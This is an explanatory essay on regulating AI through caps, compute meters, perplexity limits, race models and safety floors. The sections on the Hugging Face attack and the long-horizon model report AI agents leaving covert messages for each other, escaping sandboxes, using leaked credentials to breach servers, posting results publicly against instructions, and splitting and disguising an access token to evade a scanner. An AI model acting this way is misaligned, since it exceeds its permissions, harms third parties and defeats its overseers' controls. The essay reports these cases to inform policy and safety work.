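### How a limit on Japanese cars changed the cars

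In 1981, under American pressure, Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. The limit was on the number of cars, so a small hatchback counted the same as a large sedan.

The economist Robert Feenstra studied the results in work published in 1984 and 1988. He estimated how much buyers paid for features such as size, power and equipment, which let him separate price increases due to better cars from price increases for the same car. He attributed about two-thirds of the initial price rise to better cars. Japanese pickup trucks, which faced a tariff instead of a numerical limit, were upgraded much less.

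This happens because scarcity adds roughly the same amount to the price of every car. If a cheap car costs $5,000, an expensive one costs $10,000 and the limit adds $1,000 to both, the cheap car's price rises by 20% and the expensive one's by only 10%. Some buyers switch to the expensive car, and manufacturers put more into each car they are allowed to sell.

The same thing could happen with tokens. Suppose a million tokens cost $1 from a basic model and $10 from an advanced one, and a cap adds $5 to both. The advanced model would then cost 2.5 times as much as the basic one instead of ten times as much, so customers would have more reason to choose it. The advanced model is probably also the more dangerous one. A regulator could reduce this effect by counting each advanced token as ten basic ones, but it would then need a way to rate the models.

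The quality gains that Feenstra measured under the limit on cars were in features that buyers could see and were willing to pay for. A limit on AI would likewise mostly push developers to make their models more capable, which wouldn't necessarily make them safer. A customer can see that a model writes better code, but not that its developer spent another month looking for rare failures, so the extra month doesn't raise the price. Customers do notice some kinds of reliability, such as fewer wrong answers, and a limit might improve those.

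### The Hugging Face attack

Limits on releases, users and customers' tokens don't cover a model that only its developer uses. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much this gap can matter.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of the 898 tasks, an AI agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes had access to an internal server for installing software. Agents used that server to leave each other messages, and then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

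Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. They found 14 users' login credentials on the public internet and used them along with flaws in the site's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, between July 10 and 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

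An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but in the same internal tests. The attack could still have happened even if a government had banned every new public release that summer.

In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. After a monitoring alert on June 27, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A release limit would have given OpenAI little reason to take them more seriously, because its compliance would not have depended on them.

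A regulator can't assume that an unreleased model is contained, because developers can run internal models with less protection than released ones. The agents in the tests lacked the cyber safeguards and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its public products. Leaving these out made sense, since a test with every safeguard on can't show what the model is able to do.

### A model that worked for too long

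On July 20, the day it connected its agents to the attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a different internal problem. A model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, often kept trying to get around restrictions that would usually have stopped earlier models.

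In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. But the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when it needed the token.

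OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on these failures. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless alone. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

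OpenAI considers this a success for gradual deployment, and that view has some merit. Its existing tests had missed these problems, and a small group of monitored users found them. A rule banning all internal use before release would have prevented that discovery, and the public might have found the problems instead. But the first stage already had effects outside the company. The unreleased model contributed a better training method through the GitHub post, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

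### Covering internal use

A cap on public deployment would probably increase internal deployment, because a developer that can't sell a model can still use it for research. The gap between public and internal models is already large without a cap. BusinessToday's *'Stop training new models'* relays an Axios report that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than the public ones. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

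Some lawyers think regulation should apply to these models, or already does. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a limit designed for the gap. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. Before using one internally for anything but safety testing, a developer would have to send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies that exact version, and then wait. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

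The proposal would let a developer train the next checkpoint during the wait, partly because forbidding this would give the developer a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. An auditor could also verify the waiting period without judging how good the tests were. However, the wait exempts safety testing, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a safety test, so a delay alone wouldn't have prevented it. The rule would also need standards for how developers contain models during testing.

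### Fixing capacity but not its use

A limit on computing power covers both public and internal use, because both need chips. But a company can still choose how to use the chips it has.

*Regulating a Monopolist through Capacity Control* (Zou, 2026) studies a regulator with this problem. A monopolist knows its own costs, builds capacity, and then decides how much of it to use. The regulator can require a minimum capacity, such as 400 rooms in a hotel, but can't require the hotel to fill them.

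For example, suppose customers will pay 13 − *q* per unit when the company sells *q* units. Building a capacity of *k* costs *k*²/2, and running it costs θ per unit sold. With no rule, the company builds only what it will use, which is (13 − θ)/3. After it has built the capacity, the construction cost is gone whatever it does, so it sells up to (13 − θ)/2 if it has room. A minimum capacity of 3.5 then affects three companies differently:

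| Running cost θ | Capacity and sales without the rule | Capacity with the rule | Sales with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |

The minimum doesn't change what the most efficient company does. The company with intermediate costs builds more capacity and uses all of it. The company with the highest costs sells more than before but leaves some capacity idle, and raising the minimum further would only increase the idle amount. Zou shows that this waste can be part of the best available policy, because the regulator can't tell which companies will leave capacity idle, and any smaller capacity option it offered them would also be available to the others.

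Zou writes about minimums for monopolists, not caps on AI. A cap on chips is simpler than a minimum in one respect, since a developer can't use chips it doesn't have. But a cap on the total still lets the developer decide how to divide its chips among serving customers, training a new model, running internal agents and doing safety research.

Zou's point about construction costs also suggests that if a government suddenly limits public use after a developer has built its data centers, the developer could shift a lot of computing power to internal work. Suppose a chip costs $1.50 an hour to buy and 50 cents an hour to run. An internal experiment worth $1 an hour wouldn't justify buying a chip, but it would justify running one that would otherwise sit idle. If developers expected the limit years ahead, they would instead buy fewer chips.

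### What a meter on a chip could verify

The computing power that goes into a training run is roughly

*C* = *N* × *s* × *u* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *s* is how many calculations each can do per second, *u* is the share of that speed the developer achieves, and *t* is the time in seconds. If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, the total is about 3 × 10²⁵, or a third of the threshold in California's SB 53. A regulator can count the chips, but it needs records or meters for the rest.

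*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanisms built into chips that could help verify how developers use them. A secure meter could record how much computing a chip has done, and encrypted connections could show which chips work together. Other mechanisms could confirm where a chip is, or stop it from working without a current license. A regulator could use such licenses to enforce a cap directly, instead of discovering a violation afterward. The main obstacle is that the chips sit in the developer's own buildings, so they need protection from tampering by skilled and well-funded owners. O'Gara and colleagues treat preventing tampering and protecting trade secrets as open research problems.

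A regulator might also want to know what kind of work the chips are doing. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions doesn't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests limiting fast communication to small groups of perhaps 128 chips, with only slow connections between groups. Such groups could serve customers but would lack the bandwidth to take part in a large training run. Inspectors could also record the power use of chips doing approved work and compare later readings with that record. In simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter outside the chips could detect the regular rhythm of a large training run's power use, though other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off.

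These methods could make a limit on computing power fairly easy to enforce, but it would loosen over time as developers find better algorithms. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year (an invented rate), the same chips would do eight times as much after three years. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt to AI progress would have to cover algorithms and data as well. Scher cites research finding that developers came up with about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. That is too little for inspectors to find reliably. A cap would still slow this research somewhat, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements appear only at scale.

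### When safety research improves capability

A regulator can meter how much computing power a developer uses, but not what the research is for. If the regulator caps computing power but exempts safety work, a developer can relabel ordinary research as safety work, just as it could under a required safety budget. With a cap of 100 units, a developer that relabels 20 units can use 120 for ordinary research. Without an exemption, safety work uses computing power that the developer could otherwise use for its products, and a developer that gains little itself from safety may cut that work first.

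A developer can benefit from an exemption without lying. OpenAI's long-running model stayed aligned for longer after OpenAI trained it to remember instructions during long tasks, which probably also made it more useful. The improved training method that the model posted on GitHub came from an evaluation.

Scher lists ways to check the purpose of research, including full-time auditors inside companies, AI systems that review code, and research plans that developers must submit in advance. These would catch crude relabeling, such as training a new product under a safety budget, but they don't help when the work really is both safety research and product development. A narrower exemption might work better. For example, it could cover only the monitoring of other models, since an auditor can check that the monitoring system ran and how much computing power it used.

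### Limiting capability itself

A limit on capability avoids the labeling problem because it applies to the result, whatever the developer calls the research. However, capability is hard to measure well.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes one. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *i*th token of a text a probability *p*ᵢ before seeing it, its average error over *n* tokens is

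*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

and its perplexity is *e*ᴸ. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will go below until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A regulator could turn this into an adaptive speed limit by allowing a certain improvement per period.

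A model's average error per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average errors are 1 and 0.8, so the second wrongly looks better. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also have to agree on which text to use.

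Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki acknowledges. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, so a regulator couldn't say which level is dangerous. Nobody knows the lowest level a model could reach, and near that level a small reduction in perplexity may mean a large gain in ability. Perplexity also doesn't measure progress made after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without reducing its perplexity.

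Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a perplexity limit worthwhile but weaker than other ways to slow AI down. They warn that a developer could build a very capable model that scores badly on perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

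Other measures are less developed. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes limiting how independently and persistently a model pursues goals. Such a limit would address the persistence behind both of OpenAI's incidents, but Boddy and Joseph hope to measure these traits from the model's internal activity and haven't yet tested that method.

If regulators limited only perplexity, developers would have a reason to put more effort into later training, including reinforcement learning. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had gone through reinforcement learning that spring. OpenAI later found that unauthorized communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

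## What changes when developers compete or build on each other's models?

A developer with no competitors can slow down without losing customers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't, so each has to guess what the others will do before deciding how careful to be. Developers also sell their models to companies that adapt them for hospitals, banks or travel agencies, and a safety rule for one company in that chain can change how much safety work another does.

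### The reward for arriving first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) began the formal study of AI races. According to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each developer in that model decides once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The more valuable it is to arrive first, the more safety a developer is willing to give up.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Two equally capable developers can each be careful or rush. The winner's system causes a disaster 2% of the time if the winner was careful and 20% of the time if it rushed, and a disaster leaves both developers with nothing. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time, but one that rushes against a careful rival wins 80% of the time. First place is worth 100. The table shows what a developer can expect to earn:

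| Developer's choice | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Second place is worth 0:** careful | 49 | 19.6 |
| rushes | 64 | 40 |
| **Second place is worth 60:** careful | 78.4 | 58 |
| rushes | 75.8 | 64 |

When second place is worth nothing, each developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both rush and expect 40 each, although they would expect 49 each if both were careful. When second place is worth 60, each developer does better by matching its rival, so both being careful and both rushing are stable outcomes. In this example, both being careful is not stable if second place is worth less than about 51, and both rushing is not stable if it is worth more than 85.

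Now suppose a regulator makes both developers launch on the same day. Finishing early no longer affects who wins, so each developer wins half the time whether or not it rushes. Even if second place is worth nothing, a careful developer has an expected payoff of 49, compared with 40 for one that rushes. The shared launch date removes the reward for cutting corners without requiring the regulator to check how careful either developer was.

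This works only if developers gain nothing else by rushing. A developer that skips tests and spends the time making its model more capable may still attract more customers on launch day, much as Japanese carmakers put more into each car when they couldn't export more cars. The regulator also has to divide any industry-wide limit among developers in advance. If it allocated the limit first come, first served, developers would race to use it up.

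### Stopping when a rival can see it

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh study why such an agreement is hard to reach.

In the model, two identical firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed, and each decides when to stop developing it for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Developing the technology carries a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms stop, because using the technology carries no such risk.

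A firm weighs how fast further development would raise its profits against the hazard, which is the rate at which disasters occur. In one of the paper's examples, profits grow at a rate of 0.3 + *c*/2 when the firms are level, where *c* measures how strongly the market rewards being ahead. The hazard at technology level *t* is 0.2 × exp(0.4*t*). The two rates are equal at

*t* = 2.5 × ln[(0.3 + *c*/2)/0.2]

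If the market doesn't reward being ahead (*c* = 0), the firms stop at a technology level of about 1.0, and the chance of a disaster on the way there is 22%. If *c* = 1 and the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop at a level between about 1.9 and 3.5 (the formula gives the upper limit), and the chance of a disaster is between 44% and 78%.

The firms do stop, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too. If the rival is slow to notice, it keeps going and the risk keeps growing after the first firm has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm gains by changing its own plan) where both firms race forever and disaster is certain.

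Faster detection isn't always better, though. In a version where each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, both race to disaster if trust is low. At intermediate levels of trust, they might either stop immediately or race forever. Faster detection can then make things worse at first, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again.

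In this model, the firms need to know whether a rival is still developing, and a regulator could find that out more easily than it could judge how careful the rival is. For example, meters on chips might show that a large training run has ended.

### Can competitors agree on a pace?

A permanent stop is an extreme choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can choose any speed from zero to one and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm moves above the threshold, there is a risk that lasts until safety catches up, even if the firm pauses.

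A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. To "pace" means to advance at speed *g*, in step with safety. A leading firm that paces alone gives up (1 − *g*)α in profit growth. If both firms pace, each also benefits from its rival's slower progress, so each gives up only (1 − *g*)(α − β). In the simplest version, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, and there are three cases:

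- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, because even a joint slowdown costs them more than the risk does.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing whatever happens is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the hazard is 0.9, the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, and both start at the safety threshold. Each firm's future profits are then worth 0.4 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. Both firms prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about alone, so a binding common limit would make both better off.

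When the hazard is low, the firms wouldn't welcome a deployment limit. But a disaster in the model costs them only their profits, so a hazard low enough for them to accept could still be far too high for the public. This is when society most needs a limit that developers can't refuse.

Joint pacing also depends on how quickly a firm notices that its rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed lag before release. A firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead until its rival finds out and races too. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4, while breaking the agreement is worth only 0.382 if the lag is 0.3 units of time. With a lag of 1, breaking it is worth 0.410, so the agreement fails. The longest lag at which pacing survives is about 0.61.

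This suggests that requiring developers to hold finished models back for longer could make it harder for them to trust each other to go slowly, because they may learn less about what their rivals have. The regulator could avoid this by publishing each model's capabilities during the wait. The version with hidden models also assumes that a model creates no risk until its release, which the attack on Hugging Face showed to be false.

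Firms do not choose how much safety work to do in either of Fudenberg and Koh's models. A slower pace helps by giving safety more time to catch up, but someone still has to do the safety work.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

A developer might go too fast because it wants to win and because it bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two reasons.

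The model covers three developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer picks a fixed share of its computing power for capabilities research and puts 5% into safety. A developer that reaches the end of the period earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three.

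Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, developers that put half their computing power into capability research finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The model then gives these results:

| | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
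| They compete, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no maximum delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Each developer delays until another month would remove too little hazard to be worthwhile. Under a common rule, a month is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard, because that is the monthly discount rate. A racing developer bears only a third of the hazard it adds, so its threshold triples to 0.75 points. The chance to win the prize raises the threshold by another 7.5 points, to about 8.3.

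Gan assumed that developers would use half their computing power for capability research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be, not how strong it is, so it does not establish that the contest explains nearly everything.

The two causes also multiply each other, so their shares depend on which one Gan removes first. The contest accounts for 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first and 39% if Gan removes it second, an average of 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, those shares are 69% and 20%, an average of 44%. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of only 5% to 10%, although these aren't specifically about a fast takeoff. If the starting chance is below about 12%, no contest in the model is strong enough to make developers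 spend half their computing power on capability research.

A more robust result is that developers use some of any extra safety to go faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. If a rule made every developer put 25% of its computing power into safety, they would put the other 75% into capability research. The risk would fall to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which provides for audits but doesn't limit speed, might reduce risk but wouldn't slow the race.

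In the model, publishing every capability finding immediately would slow developers as much as the common rule does, because no developer could get ahead of the others. Real companies would keep some findings secret, and Gan notes that foreign rivals could read the published ones.

### Limiting only one developer

When one developer in Gan's model cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow down too, but only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, a reduction about 27% as large as the rule would achieve if it applied to all three. With a smaller prize, the other two would speed up in response to a slight slowdown by the first.

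Under the payoffs in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a limit on one firm can remove a competitor's reason to hold back. Suppose a regulator permanently freezes one firm's technology in the example where pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm. The other firm then gets 0.5 from pacing and about 0.526 from racing, so it races. Before the freeze, it had a reason to hold back because its rival would hold back too, but the frozen rival stands still whatever the other firm does.

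A limit on one developer's sales can also send its customers elsewhere. If a share *d* of the lost use moves to a rival, and each unit of use causes harm *h*₁ at the capped developer and *h*₂ at the rival, total harm falls only if

*d* × *h*₂ < *h*₁

If the rival is half as safe (*h*₂ = 2*h*₁), the cap increases harm once more than half of the lost use moves to the rival. Users can easily switch chatbots, so this could happen quickly. A cap on a developer with unusually dangerous models can still be worthwhile, because its customers would move to safer ones.

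Countries face the same problem. A rule that binds every American developer may be a common limit within the United States, but from a Chinese competitor's perspective it restricts only rivals. The American limits on remote computing instead slow Chinese developers but not American ones. American companies can then slow down somewhat without falling behind, but they don't have to. A foreign rival's progress may also restrict how long a domestic limit can last.

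### A race in the laboratory

These models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a simple race.

The analysis covers 338 participants recruited online. Each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

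Choosing Unsafe raised a player's own risk of a setback, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. A player who won or tied for first lost everything if a setback occurred. Participants often chose Unsafe, even though in the 90% treatment two players who always chose Safe would average 59 points each in a race of average length, compared with about 7 each for two who always chose Unsafe.

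The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players didn't choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. (The researchers added the 10% treatment later.)

The main finding, from a further analysis, was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the pacing models' assumption that restraint depends on what the rival does.

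The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often after a round in which both had chosen Safe, but the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not in another (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which only the leading player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

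Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their central findings are exploratory, so another experiment would have to confirm them. They also point out that every treatment had the same amount of competition. The experiment therefore can't show that competition makes people act less safely, only how people behave once they are competing. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer endangers other people too, which could make it more cautious or less.

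### How a weak safety floor can backfire

Many AI products involve two companies. A developer trains a general model, and a specialist adapts it, for example into a tool for screening patients. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask what happens when a regulator sets a safety floor, or minimum level of safety, for one or both companies.

The game has four steps:

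1. The regulator announces the floors.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model up to a safety level *d*, at a cost of *d*².
4. The specialist raises it to a final level *s*, at a cost of (*s* − *d*)².

Customers pay more for a safer product, so the revenue is *s*. If the companies split it equally, the developer earns ½*s* − *d*² and the specialist earns ½*s* − (*s* − *d*)².

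Without a floor, another unit of safety brings the specialist ½ and costs it 2(*s* − *d*), so the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever the developer provides. The developer knows this and provides 0.25 itself. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeded. If the developer does nothing, the specialist has to do all the safety work to meet the requirement. The specialist agrees, because it gets 0.245 in revenue and pays about 0.240 in costs. The developer earns 0.245 without spending anything, up from 0.1875 before the requirement. Final safety falls to 0.49.

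The fall can be larger. In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and the lowest of them reduces it by about a quarter. Without a floor, if the developer did nothing, the specialist would raise safety only to 0.25 and both would lose revenue. With a floor, the developer can do nothing and rely on the specialist to meet it. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor reduces safety however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

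Floors for both companies can avoid the problem:

| Floors | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |

With floors of 0.5 and 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more. They couldn't reach this result with a promise alone, because once the developer had provided 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75, leaving the developer worse off than with no promise. The floors make the promise binding, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

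### Why another model finds no backfiring

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one developer that serves several competing companies and gets a different answer. A floor on those companies' safety investment never reduces anyone's investment in safety. If the floor is below what they would choose anyway, nothing changes. If it is higher, they invest more, and the developer invests at least as much as before.

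Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Costs seem especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' game, each extra unit of safety costs the specialist more than the last, while customers pay the same for every unit, so the specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives. In Tsoy's model, companies buy safety training data at a constant price and each additional batch prevents fewer accidents, so they aim for a fixed total. If the target is 10, they add 6 when the developer provides 4, and 10 when it provides nothing. A floor of 9 gives the developer no new opportunity to do less, because the companies would have made up any shortfall without it.

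It also matters when the companies agree on payment. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate fees after they see how much the developer has invested, so a developer that invests less can't charge as much. In the other game, the companies settle the split before anyone does any work.

Which model is more realistic probably depends on the type of failure. A travel agency can collect examples of bad legal advice and train its chatbot to avoid them, so Tsoy's assumptions seem reasonable there. It would struggle much more to repair a model that deceives its users, so a rapidly rising cost is more plausible in that case. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

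In Tsoy's model, the developer also gains more from safety work the more companies it serves, so a cap on customers could weaken its incentive to do that work. A cap has the same effect on a single developer that benefits from its safety work through deployment.

### Floors that a regulator can't check

Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for any company that misses its floor, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. If the regulator can't check safety at either level, the floors have no effect, and the companies in both models choose what they would without regulation.

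The regulator may be able to check only the finished product, for example by counting how often a medical tool gives the wrong dose. In the example from Laufer and colleagues' game, a safety floor of 1 for the specialist alone still brings final safety to 1, so the policy can work even if the regulator can't verify the developer's effort. But the developer then takes all the profit and the specialist only breaks even, so any extra expense would drive the specialist out of the market. A cautious regulator might respond by choosing a lower floor, but a floor that is too low makes the product less safe than having no floor.

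When models can recognize tests, it is hard for a regulator to know what level of true safety a floor requires. Suppose the regulator correctly estimates from accident records that unregulated products have a safety level of 0.5, and sets a floor of 0.6 for the specialist. If products score 0.15 higher in tests than in real use, one with a true safety level of 0.45 will pass. With a true floor that low, the developer does best by doing nothing, so the floor reduces true safety from 0.5 to 0.45. The regulator may think safety has risen to 0.6, unless it also tested the old product, which would have scored 0.65.

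## How fast should deployment be allowed when the danger is uncertain?

A regulator has to set a limit before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is. If the limit is too strict, the public loses useful products, and if it is too loose, people get hurt. The regulator can reduce the risk of both mistakes by starting cautiously and changing the limit as evidence comes in. How well this works depends on who has the evidence and how the developer uses the extra time.

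### A tax or a cap?

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator that doesn't know a company's costs should set a price or a quantity. For AI, the price could be a tax on each unit of use, and the quantity could be a cap on total use. A cap fixes the amount of use, but the regulator can't be sure how much profit the developer will give up. If the regulator sets a tax instead, it can't be sure how much use will result.

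*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) summarizes Weitzman's result that regulating quantity works better than regulating price when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits. In that case, a small mistake in the price causes a large change in quantity. For AI, a cap is therefore better if the harm from another unit of use rises faster than the profit from it falls.

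For example, suppose the developer's profit from the *q*th unit of use is equally likely to be 16 − *q* or 24 − *q*, and the regulator must act before it learns which. The best amount of use is the point where the profit from another unit equals the harm. The table shows what happens if the regulator chooses the best cap or the best tax for average conditions:

| Harm from the *q*th unit | Best amount of use | Use under a cap | Use under a tax |
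|---|---|---|---|
| 3*q* (rises steeply) | 4 or 6 | 5 | 1 or 9, with a tax of 15 |
| *q*/3 (rises slowly) | 12 or 18 | 15 | 11 or 19, with a tax of 5 |

When harm rises steeply with use, the cap misses the best amount by 1 and the tax misses it by 3. When harm rises slowly, the errors are reversed. A tax therefore suits ordinary failures such as wrong answers, since the thousandth conversation does about as much harm as the first. A cap suits a danger that grows quickly once use passes a certain level.

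The regulator in this example knows the harm but is unsure about the profit. With AI, a regulator is at least as unsure about the harm as about the profit. If it misjudges only the harm, a tax and a cap produce equally large errors, because the developer responds to its own profit and not to the harm. Such a regulator probably gains more by learning about the danger than by choosing carefully between a tax and a cap.

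### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator that can learn. In each period, a developer decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and can't scale it back down later. People learn about the technology by using it and also by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. Learning through use may spread a harmful technology, but waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

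The developer knows everything the regulator knows and possibly more, but the regulator can't tell how much more. The developer also gives less weight to harm, relative to gains, than society does. The regulator could respond with taxes, subsidies, caps or a mixture. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which works like this:

1. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it ran the company itself, using only its own evidence.
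2. It forbids the developer to go faster than that, but lets it go slower without a penalty.
3. As new evidence arrives from use or from the passage of time, the regulator decides how much further expansion to allow.

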